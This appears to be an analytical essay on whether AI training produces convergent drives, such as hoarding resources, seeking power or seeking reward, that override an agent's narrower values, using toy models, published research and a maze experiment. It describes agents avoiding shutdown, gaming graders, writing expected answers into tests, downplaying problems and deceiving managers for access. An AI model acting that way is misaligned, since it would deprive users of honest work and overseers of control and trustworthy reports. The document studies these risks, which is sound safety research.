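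Udell accepts that a common policy's behavior is "completely undetermined" outside the contexts of the values behind it. He treats this as unimportant because, by definition, no shard applies there. But a convergent drive applies nearly everywhere. Where the data value does not apply, the agent's drive for better tools still does, and it may be the only value that bears on the choice. Bargaining would then protect customers in familiar cases, but the drive would determine what the agent does in many new ones.

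### What training does to an agent that hoards

A convergent drive may also be weaker than its critics suppose, regardless of which values oppose it, because gathering resources takes time away from the task. If the hearing-aid agent spends its morning getting access to the warehouse system, the payroll and the website in case they prove useful, customers wait longer, its score falls and training weakens the habit. A large enough penalty could cancel the effect of frequent reward.

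This argument does not depend on foresight or on a decent value happening to be active. It also avoids a problem that arose in the case for power-seeking, that supervisors could not tell an agent that wanted processors for the job from one that wanted them for itself. Wasted time lowers the score whatever the motive, so nobody has to identify it. An agent would probably learn both a desire for resources and some limit on it, such as getting what the job requires and then starting work.

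Training can teach an agent to limit a drive only in the situations it covers. Suppose each training task lasts an afternoon. Spending a month gathering access would be pointless, because the task would end before the agent could use any of it. If the company then puts the agent to work for a year, spending that month might bring benefits worth several times the effort. The agent has never been in a situation where hoarding on that scale is useful, so its training has given it no practice in stopping.

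An agent's learned limit on gathering may itself be context-bound. An agent that gathers only what the job requires and one that gathers until the deadline is close will behave alike when every task has a deadline, but very differently when there is none. The second agent's restraint, like the concern for customer data, depends on a cue that may be missing. Trainers can add longer tasks with looser deadlines, but these take more time and computing power. *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* lists enough training time and enough training environments among the conditions its plan needs to succeed.

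The penalty also applies only to waste that affects the agent's own score. Suppose reserving forty spare processors helps the agent finish sooner but leaves another team with none. Training will reward the reservation unless the score includes the other team's delay. Penalties for lost time therefore make an indiscriminate hoarder unlikely, but they are much less effective against an agent that takes only what helps it, even when this harms others.

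### People and their many values

The fourth argument appeals to humans, the one kind of generally intelligent learner that already exists. In the comments under the overview, a reader asked what would stop an agent's human-like shards "from being dominated and extinguished by the non-human shards", and whether there was any reason to expect an equilibrium. Udell replied that nothing would stop it "except those shards fighting for their own interests and succeeding to some extent". He added that the reader probably held many competing values and would be careful about letting anything alter them. He also asked why people have a complex balance of values instead of a single core value if one shard usually eliminates all the others.

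Human lives are good evidence that broadly useful drives do not always crowd out other motivations. Money, status and information help people with nearly everything, and people gain them and enjoy the results from childhood onwards. Yet an accountant may still spend her evenings coaching a children's football team and her savings on her brother's medical bills.

They are weaker evidence that an artificial agent would keep such a balance. "To some extent" could describe a value that prevails in half of all conflicts or in one out of a thousand, and Udell's reply gives no mechanism that would determine which. His remark about being careful with one's own values also relies on instrumental convergence, since it invokes a general tendency toward self-preservation to protect the particular values that a convergent drive might threaten.

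People's values may also stay balanced partly because people have little control over their own minds. Someone who wants to stop craving sweets can avoid the shop for months and may still fail, because she can't find the craving in her brain and delete it. In a follow-up comment in the same thread, one commenter acknowledged that people who understood and controlled their own cognition better might collapse onto one part of their values, but expected that they would not. Another commenter worried that an AI might be able to erase some of its desires, perhaps including those about human welfare. Human history offers little evidence on either point, because nobody has had that much control.

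Kwa regards the comparison with people as the main hope of shard theory, and thinks it supports only part of what the theory needs. The human reward system produces human values fairly reliably, but the way people turn their various tendencies into settled values is much more complicated. *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* lists conditions that would have to be true for the approach to have hope, which another researcher, Nate Soares, had asked for. Udell helped draw up the list, and one condition he contributed is that making an agent superintelligent does not lead to a few shards eliminating the others and taking complete control. He therefore treated a lasting balance as something an alignment plan has to secure, rather than assuming that the human example guaranteed it.

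One reader of *Shard Theory* noted that people have no single primary reinforcer. Sugar is rewarding, as are salt and water when the body is short of them, so several sets of values can develop in parallel. The reader contrasted this with typical reinforcement-learning agents, which engineers train toward a fairly narrow goal.

In animals, some of these rewards also depend on need. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats disliked it and learned to run away from the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer to get salt, although they had only ever found it unpleasant. Pope attributes this to circuits, supplied by the genome, that learn to predict saltiness and can make whatever predicts it attractive when the body is short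 of salt.

An appetite that depends on need in this way leaves room for other motives once the animal has enough. An artificial agent's appetite for computing power has no such limit unless its designers or its training provide one. Pope thinks artificial systems can have something similar to the brain's several signals. He points to language models trained on text labelled for good and bad behaviour, which developers can then set to produce the good kind, and he imagines adding labels for politeness, factual accuracy and other qualities. Developers might use such labels to keep a concern for customer data active while an agent plans, not only when an address appears on its screen. They would still have to teach the agent what counts as customer data in unfamiliar plans.

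## The case that the danger is misdescribed

Both sides of the dispute have so far assumed that a trained pull toward power differs from ordinary good planning, and that training rewards this pull more widely than almost anything else. Some critics deny the first assumption, and others deny the second.

### Prudence under another name

One critic responded to the argument that ordinary task training makes agents want power for its own sake. The critic accepted the argument's predictions about how agents will behave but attributed that behavior to instrumental convergence. On this view, a general-purpose agent has to cope with whatever billions of people and other AI systems ask of it. It keeps some money and computing time in reserve in case something goes wrong, just as a programmer adds checks to new code even though most will never catch an error. An agent without such habits would give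 up whenever a machine failed or a price was slightly higher than expected, and nobody would want it for any purpose.

The critic also said it would not matter if researchers found circuits in the network that push toward power without calculating what the power is for. Every agent must contain parts like that, because at some level it has to stop weighing reasons and act. A muscle contracts when a nerve signal reaches it, and the movement is still a means to whatever the person is trying to do.

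A proponent of the original argument replied, in another participant's paraphrase, that the critic had the levels reversed. On this account, the circuits are machinery without desires, and the desire for power belongs to the whole agent they make up. The circuits make the agent seek power for its own sake, not as part of a larger plan that requires it. The critic did not understand this reply and asked whether someone else could explain it.

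If an agent seeks power without deliberating, that doesn't show whether it wants power for its own sake. An unthinking habit can still serve another goal, as a commuter's habit of turning left at the church gets them to work. The answer depends on whether the agent stops seeking power once power is no longer useful, or is drawn to it in a way its other goals don't explain.

Another commenter suggested an intermediate possibility, in which an agent might be biased toward seeking power because it works so often, and gather too much even when a different strategy would be better. Such an agent would be mistaken about what is useful, and might stop if someone pointed out the mistake.

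### Power as a means to narrow values

Power-seeking could be common even if it is always instrumental. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that reaches a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or carry on. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the world, and assume that the agent learns a random one of the lists that fit its behaviour in training. Many lists fit equally well, because training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited.

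Under some goals compatible with the agent's training, shutting down is the best choice. If the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward for another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, carrying on becomes the better choice, because the agent can collect the reward in that state repeatedly but the reward for shutdown only once. The altered goal still fits the training, since the agent had visited neither state. If n states allow such a swap, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if n is nine.

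A shard theorist objected to the assumption that the agent picks at random among the goals compatible with its training. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still tended to head for that corner. Countless other goals, such as reaching the bottom-left square of every new maze, would have fitted its training just as well, so a random choice among all the compatible goals would hardly ever produce this behavior.

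The reply was that power-seeking may not depend on the random choice, because power would probably serve most goals an agent might have, including those active only in certain contexts. The person who replied called this a vague intuition and could not see how to make it more precise.

If the intuition is right, context-bound values may not hold convergent drives in check. The hearing-aid agent's learned concern for customer data could give it a reason to obtain administrator rights over the company's servers, because it could then stop other people from leaking records. Its wish to answer customers quickly could give it another reason to obtain them. Values that favor different actions elsewhere would all favor this step, and perhaps none would count against it.

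A defender of learned values can answer that when an agent seeks power as a means of serving a value, that value also limits how much power the agent needs. Protecting the records requires control of only the servers that hold them. A value that is active only now and then is also a poor basis for a long effort to gain power.

The proof itself depends on a long view. It requires a high discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for every step it has to wait. If the agent can reach a lasting state on step k and stay there, its discounted number of visits is:

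V = γ^(k − 1) / (1 − γ)

The swap is certain to work only if V is greater than 1. For a state ten steps away, V is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9, but only 1/256 when γ is 0.5. An agent that halves the value of a reward with each step of delay has little reason to stay on for that state. A value that is active for only an afternoon may make an agent similarly short-sighted.

But small amounts of access can add up. If forty values each lead the agent to seek a little access at different times, and the agent never gives any back, it could end up with access to everything without ever having wanted that.

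### What a test could still detect

The distinction between wanting power as a means and wanting it for itself matters only if the two sometimes lead to different behaviour. An instrumental desire should end once its object stops being useful. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which uses "terminal" to mean intrinsic, gives the example that people who want chocolate usually don't drive to the supermarket if they know it has run out.

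A researcher could tell an agent that a resource will be useless for its task, deduct points for taking it, and see whether the agent still takes it. A single trial would prove little, because the agent might give up a few points in case the researcher is wrong. The researcher would learn more by varying the odds. Suppose the agent believes that extra computing time has a probability p of adding b points to its score. If the agent wants the time only as a means, it should give up at most about p × b points for it. If it also wants the time for itself, it should give up as many as p × b + k, where k measures the extra desire.

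Suppose the time is worth 50 points to the agent if it turns out to be useful (b = 50). An agent with no extra desire for the time should give up at most 10 points for it if the probability that it is useful (p) is 0.2, 1 point if p is 0.02, and nothing if the agent is certain that the time is useless. If an agent would still give up 6 points in the last case, its extra desire (k) is worth 6 points, and prudence can't explain it.

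An agent might seek computing time it has no use for out of habit, just as people flick the light switch during a power cut although they know that nothing will happen. A reminder that the time is useless should weaken a mere habit, and a habit would not lead an agent to find a way of getting computing time that it had never used in training. Even a real desire for computing time need not dominate the agent's other motivations. An agent with a k of 6 might give up 200 points rather than lie to a customer.

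The result would matter to developers because, as *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, the same behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. If k is zero, developers might stop an agent from hoarding by guaranteeing it whatever each task requires, but that guarantee won't be enough if k is large.

So the critic is wrong that no difference would remain. But even if every actual agent wanted power only as a means, that would not be entirely reassuring. An agent that wants administrator rights only to answer customers faster may still deceive its manager to get them, in which case a purely instrumental desire for power would override honesty.

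### Rivals with a wider reach

Other critics accept that training strengthens whatever it rewards most widely, but doubt that this would be a desire for power. Ngo and colleagues had already listed convergent drives alongside the goals that people intend and goals about the supervision itself. Pleasing the grader and following instructions may be rewarded more widely than acquiring extra processors, because extra processors help with some tasks, while pleasing the grader helps on any graded task and almost every task comes with instructions.

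One critic of shard theory argues that training in more varied situations removes goals that only roughly match the reward. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate such a mismatch with the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could do equally well by wanting the coin or by wanting to reach the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. If the coin had been moved around during training, an agent that wanted only to reach the end would have lost reward.

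As training covers more kinds of task, fewer features of the world correlate with reward in all of them. An agent that pursues an imperfect correlate of reward will then lose to one that pursues reward directly. The critic draws this intuition partly from distributionally robust optimization, a field that tries to make models reliable on every group of cases. In that field, rebalancing the classes in the training data and retraining is generally enough to remove many misleading correlations.

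This turns the argument from breadth into an argument against convergent drives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stockpiling computing time raises an agent's score in 400 of a thousand tasks but lowers it in 150 that penalize unused time. Following instructions raises the score in 900 tasks and lowers it in 20 where the grader has made a mistake. Working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, raises the score in nearly all the tasks and almost never lowers it. Any realistic count must include the tasks in which a drive for resources lowers the agent's score. More varied training adds tasks like these as well as tasks in which resources help.

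Defenders of shard theory answer that developers don't want agents that game their graders, and can redesign the training when they notice it. The critic replies that developers must judge the result by some second measure, so the whole process selects for agents that do well on both measures. Defenders also object that training never gets far enough to remove every imperfect correlate, because the world is too complicated and there is always more to discover.

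The behaviour of current models supports the second objection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that initial training on text still strongly influences language models after reinforcement learning. Many models probably finish training without learning some of the tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them.

### Fitness-seekers

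*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is only one kind of fitness-seeking. Redwood uses "fitness-seeker" for an AI that wants to do well in the process that selects its motives, or wants something very close to that. Such an AI might want a high reward on the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward), care only about reinforcement for its current action, or want its developers to deploy it even if that means less reward.

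An "honest test" could distinguish some of these motivations. Developers truthfully offer the AI control over its own training in an isolated container. If it believes them, an AI that wants reward now will set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then decline to deploy it, while an AI that wants deployment will keep behaving well.

Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect motives like these. First, a fitness-seeker has one simple goal that applies in every context, so training has many opportunities to strengthen it. Second, a fitness-seeker can skip some unnecessary reasoning. An AI that tries to score well only for the sake of a distant aim must keep track of that aim and be ready to stop trying if the aim no longer requires a good score. If this readiness is never useful in training, it may disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants to score well. Kokotajlo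 used a similar argument about saved reasoning to explain how Agent-3 might come to want resources for their own sake, but here the result is a desire for good scores.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares possible motives by placing them along a causal chain that runs from an agent's actions, through passing tests and earning reward, to influence over how the deployed AI behaves. Processors come early in the chain, since they earn reward only by helping to finish the task. Reward comes just before influence, and long-term power comes after it, as something an AI could use its influence to get. An agent that wants reward can therefore adapt to whatever the task requires, while wanting processors helps an agent only where processors lead to reward.

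A general motive has the greatest advantage in unfamiliar training tasks. An agent that has no special habit for a new kind of task may still know what would score well there. If it acts on that knowledge, training strengthens the general motive behind the action. Similarly, training a language model reinforces a pattern that helps predict many texts more than one that helps with a single text.

However, the same analysis leaves room for context-bound values. An agent with a patchwork of narrower motives could score as well as one with a single desire for reward, and might act faster because it needs less reasoning. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, the agent may need just one motive for each. The analysis gives the example of a system, studied by Anthropic researchers, that cared about gaming its reward when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. A defender of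 learned values can cite that system as evidence that even reward-seeking may stay within the context that produced it, though it also shows that a context-bound value can be bad.

Redwood Research says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real systems to have mixed motives. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from 2026, reports that current AIs routinely write the expected answers to test cases into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

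These habits look more like attempts to get high scores than a drive to accumulate resources, so they are some evidence against the idea that convergent drives are already the leading unwanted motive. They don't establish that the AIs want reward, because a collection of learned tricks or a long-term plan that required high scores would produce many of the same shortcuts.

Fitness-seekers would be less dangerous than a power-hungry agent in some ways. Developers could often give them what they want without giving up much, and one copy might report another's misconduct if that earned it a reward. But Redwood Research thinks a capable enough fitness-seeker might still take power, because controlling the outcome would be more reliable than depending on unpredictable people. It also warns that more ambitious aims might replace a fitness-seeker's short-term ones during deployment.

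Someone who worries about convergent drives can add that agents are graded mostly during training. Redwood Research is unsure what a reward-seeker would do in deployment. It might act as though it were still in training, or its desire for reward might weaken as it became confident that nobody was scoring it, in which case its other motives would matter more. Money and access remain useful without a grader, so even a modest desire for them could have more effect after training than during it.

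### Obedience and honesty

Decent dispositions can benefit from breadth too. If trainers reward honesty and obedience in nearly every task, these will be broad values rather than narrow ones competing with a broad drive.

Flawed scoring favours an AI that breaks the rules. Developers can improve the scoring or, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains, change the instructions. In "inoculation prompting", they tell the AI during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. An AI that does so is then following instructions, so the reward no longer favours disobedience. However, the AI may continue to exploit flaws after the developers withdraw permission.

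Training might also leave an AI obedient but distort its idea of what users want. Redwood Research describes an AI that considers itself a helpful assistant but believes that users want whatever earns reward. If asked to fix a program, it might change the tests so that they pass and think it had helped. It would mostly behave like a reward-seeker, but it might do better if someone convinced it that the user wanted a working program. Learning this would give an AI that cared only about its score no reason to change.

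### What remains of the objection

These rival drives undermine the argument that a drive for power would dominate because training rewards it more widely than anything else. Training probably rewards pleasing the grader in more tasks than it rewards seeking power, and the same may be true of obedience. This offers little reassurance to defenders of learned values, because a strong desire for high scores could override a concern for customers just as a desire for resources could.

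The objection therefore survives only in a more general form, that some widely rewarded disposition may become stronger than an agent's context-bound values. Reward-seeking is a more likely candidate than power-seeking. Power could still matter as a means to high scores, or through a weaker desire for resources that has more effect once grading stops. Either way, the objection still assumes that a disposition rewarded in more contexts will also be stronger when it conflicts with another.

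## Whether reinforcement in many contexts adds up to dominance

Breadth of reinforcement can make a disposition stronger only if the reward from different contexts accumulates in one place.

A critic of shard theory used a very simple model to show how some shards could lose their influence. Each shard outputs one number, called a logit, and the agent follows each shard's advice with a probability that depends on how its logit compares with the others. The standard rule for turning logits into probabilities is softmax. If shard i has logit zᵢ, the agent follows it with probability:

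P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The probability that the agent follows a given shard depends only on the differences between logits. With two shards, the agent follows the one with the higher logit 73% of the time if it leads by 1, and 98% of the time if it leads by 4. The critic had in mind strategic shards that deprive simpler ones of reinforcement, but the same rule can describe a conflict between a broad drive and a narrow value.

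### One drive and twenty narrow values

Suppose an agent trains in twenty contexts. Each context has its own narrow value, such as care with customer data or punctual delivery, which is active only there. A drive for resources is active in all twenty. In each context, training reinforces the drive and the local value twenty times each. Every logit starts at zero, and each reinforcement adds 0.01 to the corresponding logit.

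Each narrow value ends up with a logit of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. In each context the drive is reinforced no more than the narrow value, but it is reinforced in all 20 contexts, so its logit reaches 20 × 20 × 0.01 = 4.0. When the drive conflicts with a narrow value, the agent follows the drive about 98% of the time.

A narrow value would match a drive reinforced twenty times as often if each of its reinforcements were twenty times as large. Trainers might well penalize a leaked medical record that much more heavily than a late reply. But they would have to do the same for every value they wanted to protect, and increase the penalties as they added contexts.

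So far, training has rewarded every use of the resource-gathering drive. Now suppose that half of its 400 uses are over-pursuit, such as reserving processors the task doesn't need, and that each of these lowers the drive's logit by 0.01. The gains and losses cancel out, so the logit stays at 0 and the agent follows the drive in about 45% of conflicts. This supports the argument that training restrains an agent that hoards, but only if penalties are almost as common as rewards. If training penalizes a quarter of the uses, the logit still reaches 2.0 and the drive prevails in 86% of conflicts. The drive loses its lead only when training penalizes at least 47.5% of its uses.

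### One shared strength or many separate ones

These results depend on the drive having a single logit. Suppose instead that the agent learns the drive's strength separately in each context. Each logit then receives twenty reinforcements and reaches 0.2, the same as the local value's logit, so the agent follows the drive in half of all conflicts. The agent still seeks resources in every context, but being reinforced in many contexts no longer gives the drive an advantage.

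A neural network could easily fall between these extremes. Let c be the share of each reinforcement that carries over to every other context, and let N be the number of contexts. If no use is penalized, the drive leads a narrow value by 0.2 × (N − 1) × c. The table shows how often the agent then follows the drive.

| Contexts | Nothing carries over | 1% carries over | 10% carries over | Everything carries over |
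|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 51% | 59% | 98% |
| 100 | 50% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a thousand contexts, even slight sharing gives the drive a large advantage. But the formula assumes that reinforcement in each context strengthens the drive equally in all the others. If reinforcement for reserving processors for research affects only the 29 most similar contexts, the formula should use thirty contexts instead of a thousand. At 1% sharing, the agent would then follow the drive in about 51% of conflicts.

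There are reasons to expect a good deal of sharing in language models. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats a model's motivations as high-level features that the model uses to simulate a character, and that sit between its input and the lower-level features that select each token. On this view, these features stay much the same from one environment to another, and training reinforces them along with the outputs they produce. A feature for ambition that was active in thousands of tasks would work much like the single logit, but so would a feature for conscientiousness, which trainers would presumably also reward in many tasks.

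Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a more limited kind of sharing, in which a model's tendency to act on a motivation and its skill in doing so both spread from one domain to another according to how similar the domains are.

Training also favours different strengths of a drive in different contexts, wherever the agent can distinguish those contexts. In the earlier invented example, stockpiling computing time helps in 400 of a thousand tasks and hurts in 150. An agent whose drive to stockpile is equally strong in every task will stockpile too much in the 150 or too little in the 400. An agent that can tell the two groups apart can stockpile in the 400 and not in the 150, so it will score higher.

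But the agent could learn this distinction in two ways. It could acquire 400 local habits of stockpiling, or a general pull toward resources with 150 exceptions. Both would produce the same behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent with local habits would have no particular reason to stockpile, while an agent with the general pull would do so by default.

### Rewards that no longer teach anything

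The illustration adds 0.01 for every success, but most training algorithms reinforce an action according to its advantage over the agent's usual result. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, works through the consequences for a softmax policy. The change in an action's logit is proportional to:

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the agent takes action i, rᵢ is the reward for that action, and r̄ is the agent's average reward over all its actions. Once the agent succeeds almost every time, r̄ is nearly as high as the reward for success, so further successes hardly change the probabilities. A drive that appears in a million successful attempts may therefore be no stronger than one that appears in ten thousand.

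The Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested, has a similar consequence. A trait present in every attempt has no covariance with success, because there are no attempts without it to compare. Counting every task in which resources are useful therefore exaggerates the advantage of breadth. The count should include only tasks in which the agent sometimes goes without extra resources and does worse without them.

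Geodesic's formula also explains how a small early lead can grow. Suppose an untrained agent fails 91% of the time, succeeds out of a wish to help 6% of the time, and succeeds out of a desire for resources 3% of the time. Both motives earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage. But the wish to help is twice as common, so its logit rises twice as fast. If training follows the formula exactly, by the time the agent succeeds in 99% of attempts, the original ratio of 2 to 1 has become about 28 to 1.

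Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that the ratio keeps increasing as long as some worse action remains possible. Real training also involves luck, because the algorithm estimates each update from a limited sample of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions started at the same probability, but some runs came to favour one and some the other. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced this variation.

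The same model can represent motives that lead to identical behaviour in training. Geodesic compared a pattern of thought that usually failed with two that did equally well in training, one aligned and one misaligned. Outside training, the aligned pattern still completed the task, but the misaligned one usually didn't. Three runs began with different mixtures of the two successful patterns. Their training results were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training.

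The same could happen to the agent that requests forty processors for an experiment. Whichever is more common at the start, the wish to finish the job or the wish for processors, is likely to grow. If the wish to finish the job starts out more common in most tasks, training in more tasks could increase its lead.

A head start is less secure when the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, an agent can complete 80% of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earns 1. If the hack is rare enough at first, the agent learns the honest method, but with enough further training it switches to the hack, because in this model exact updates always lead eventually to the most rewarded action. A decent value that began ahead of a drive for resources could therefore stay ahead if the two earned equal rewards, but if the drive earned more, the head start would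 only delay the drive from taking over.

Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models learn in the same way. But it cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues gave language models a mixture of tendencies before reinforcement learning and found that training could produce a similar pattern. All of Geodesic's own simulations involve a single task, so they can't show how the variety of tasks affects the result.

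### How variety could favour a general motive

The behavioral selection model predicts a motive's influence from how strongly the resulting behaviour leads training to select that motive and how likely the motive was before selection began. In the model, this works like Bayesian updating, in which evidence revises a prior probability. A general motive has more opportunities to be selected, but it may also be less likely at the start. The model does not specify how much extra selection would make up for a lower starting probability.

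*Physics of RL* tries to calculate one for reward-seeking. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which the agent reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. If p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, the expected reward in one environment is:

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

The reward-seeking skill, s, is the average reward the agent gets when it reasons about reward, and the local skill, l, is the average reward it gets when it doesn't. Reward-seeking starts with an advantage if s is greater than l. Both skills can improve up to the same ceiling, and each improves faster the more often the agent uses it.

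A rare motive is hard to reinforce in a single environment. As the log-odds of reward-seeking increase, R changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(s − l), which is tiny when p is tiny. If p is 0.001, s is 0.6 and l is 0.5, the rate is about 0.0001. The rate for the local skill is (1 − p) × l(1 − l), or about 0.25, which is 2,500 times larger. If all these quantities are equally easy to learn, the local skill will catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common, and the pressure toward reward-seeking will disappear.

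Reward-seeking can still win in one environment if it starts with a large advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without one if the agent gets better at it very quickly. *Physics of RL* calls this ease of improvement "learnability". One reader of the piece suggested that reasoning about reward might help an agent discover effective strategies, but that a more specific drive might make them easier to find.

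Adding environments changes the balance between reward-seeking and local skills when one transfers better than the other. Suppose that an improvement in any environment has the same proportional effect, c, in every other one, and that these effects add up. With N similar environments, learning proceeds 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast as in one. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, adding environments speeds up the learning of reward-seeking but barely changes how fast each local skill is learned. With enough environments, reward-seeking becomes common before the local skills can remove its advantage.

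*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which this happens the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is to begin with, the higher the critical diversity. The boundary is almost a straight line on a log-log graph, so if, for example, making reward-seeking a hundred times rarer multiplied the critical diversity by ten, making it another hundred times rarer would multiply it by about ten again.

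This relationship held under some changes to the set-up. In further simulations, the environments differed in difficulty and were scattered through an abstract space, with more transfer between closer ones. The simulations covered up to 10,000 environments and several arrangements of the space, including one with 100 dimensions. The lines remained roughly straight, with similar slopes. But the author had rescaled the arrangements to give them comparable starting points, so the absolute numbers mean little, and a developer could not use them to work out how many environments would be too many.

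The model is heavily simplified. For example, it treats reward-seeking as either present or absent in each attempt, and assumes that improving a local skill never helps a reward-seeking agent. *Physics of RL* suggests measuring these quantities in small language models before relying on the details. One proposal is to train a language model to reason about reward fairly often, then check whether reward-seeking needs less of this initial boost as the number of environments increases.

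### Results from trained models

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, December 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning with language models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

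The twenty-context illustration shows why a fixed budget matters. Suppose training can reinforce the drive only 400 times in total, and the narrow values must share another 400 reinforcements. In a single context, the drive and the narrow value both reach a strength of 4.0 and prevail equally often. With two contexts, the drive still reaches 4.0 but each narrow value reaches only 2.0, so the agent follows the drive 88% of the time. With twenty, each narrow value is reinforced even less, and the agent follows the drive 98% of the time.

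Something similar may happen to methods of solving problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and derives conditions under which training makes a correct strategy less common. A difficult strategy specific to one field could decline this way as the model comes to use easier ones. But the result concerns competition between ways of reaching the same answer, so it provides little evidence about what happens when two values call for different outcomes.

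Evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI found that the model o3 sided more with its grader later in a training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The toy scaling law could fit both results, since one model might have crossed the boundary and the other not. The law is therefore hard to refute unless someone also measures how common reward-seeking was at the start and how varied the training was.

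### From reward to power

*Physics of RL* notes that much of its analysis could apply to any pattern of thought that helps in enough of training, such as instrumental power-seeking. The starting probability would still matter, and learning would still need to transfer between environments. The assumption that the general motive has an advantage in skill is harder to apply.

Reasoning about reward should help, or at least do no harm, on almost any task if the model is intelligent enough, can work out what earns reward, and is not penalized for thinking longer. Gathering resources has no such general advantage. In the earlier example with a thousand tasks, suppose that stockpiling gains 5 points in each of the 400 tasks where it helps and loses 10 in each of the 150 where it hurts. The net result is a gain of 500 points. If each loss is 15 points instead, the net result is a loss of 250. Adding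 more tasks of the same kinds would then weaken a shared drive for resources.

Transfer may be weaker too. Working out what a grader wants involves similar reasoning in many tasks, but persuading an administrator to grant access has little in common with saving money on freight. An agent might become much better at acquiring one resource without improving at acquiring the others. Reinforcement in many contexts would strengthen a general drive for power only if the agent represented processors, passwords and cash as examples of the same thing, at least when deciding what to pursue.

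Power also depends on local skills, since forty processors are useless to an agent that can't write the program to run on them. *Physics of RL* describes a variant in which reward-seeking becomes more effective as local skills improve, and predicts that this would make reward-seeking more likely. By the same reasoning, a drive for resources could become more useful as the agent becomes more competent.

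A reader of *Physics of RL* argued that the model should include how much training a skill requires. If one general skill can replace a thousand local ones, it will take little training by comparison. But if it is "basically parasitic on local skill", improving the local skills directly may be more effective. Resource-gathering is closer to the second case, since an agent with more processors still needs to know how to program. It also takes time away from the task, so a realistic model would have to include that time as well as the training needed to learn the drive.

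The same reader pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes very well too, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Someone else agreed, and guessed that most abstract reasoning skills are equally general. This is a problem for any argument that something will dominate an agent's motivations just because it is reinforced in many contexts. Training might strengthen an agent's arithmetic in every task it attempts, but nobody expects a desire to do arithmetic to override the agent's other motivations.

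The vocabulary of these models can hide the difference between influencing many of an agent's actions and dominating its motivations. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes the behavioral selection model's definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it. By this measure, arithmetic has enormous influence over an agent that keeps a company's accounts, because almost every entry would be different without it, but the agent might still never put arithmetic ahead of anything it values.

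The twenty-context illustration assumes that the drive is a motive, because the drive's logit represents how strongly it competes with other values. Training could instead make the agent very good at obtaining resources and leave its other values to determine when it does so. The comparison with arithmetic is limited, however, because an agent doing a sum is finished once it has the answer, while an agent that needs processors must decide how many are enough. If training repeatedly rewarded it for erring on the high side, it could acquire a general bias toward taking more, which has no obvious counterpart in arithmetic.

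## Whether means become ends: evidence from small trained agents and from people

An agent biased toward taking more than it needs might stop once it can see that taking more is pointless, or it might keep wanting more for its own sake. Small game-playing agents sometimes keep collecting things that are no longer useful, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued that people do too.

### Keys that open nothing

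In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches and uses up one key to open each chest it reaches. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

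In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it was distracted by the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. It then spent the rest of the game trying to collect those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

Koch and colleagues did not count the surplus keys, and gave only a rough idea of how much reward the agent lost by collecting them. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% for every step of delay, so a detour of 100 steps would make the last chest worth about 10% less. The agent also earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. That gap may overstate the loss from hoarding, because even a perfect agent would earn less in mazes where it could open fewer chests.

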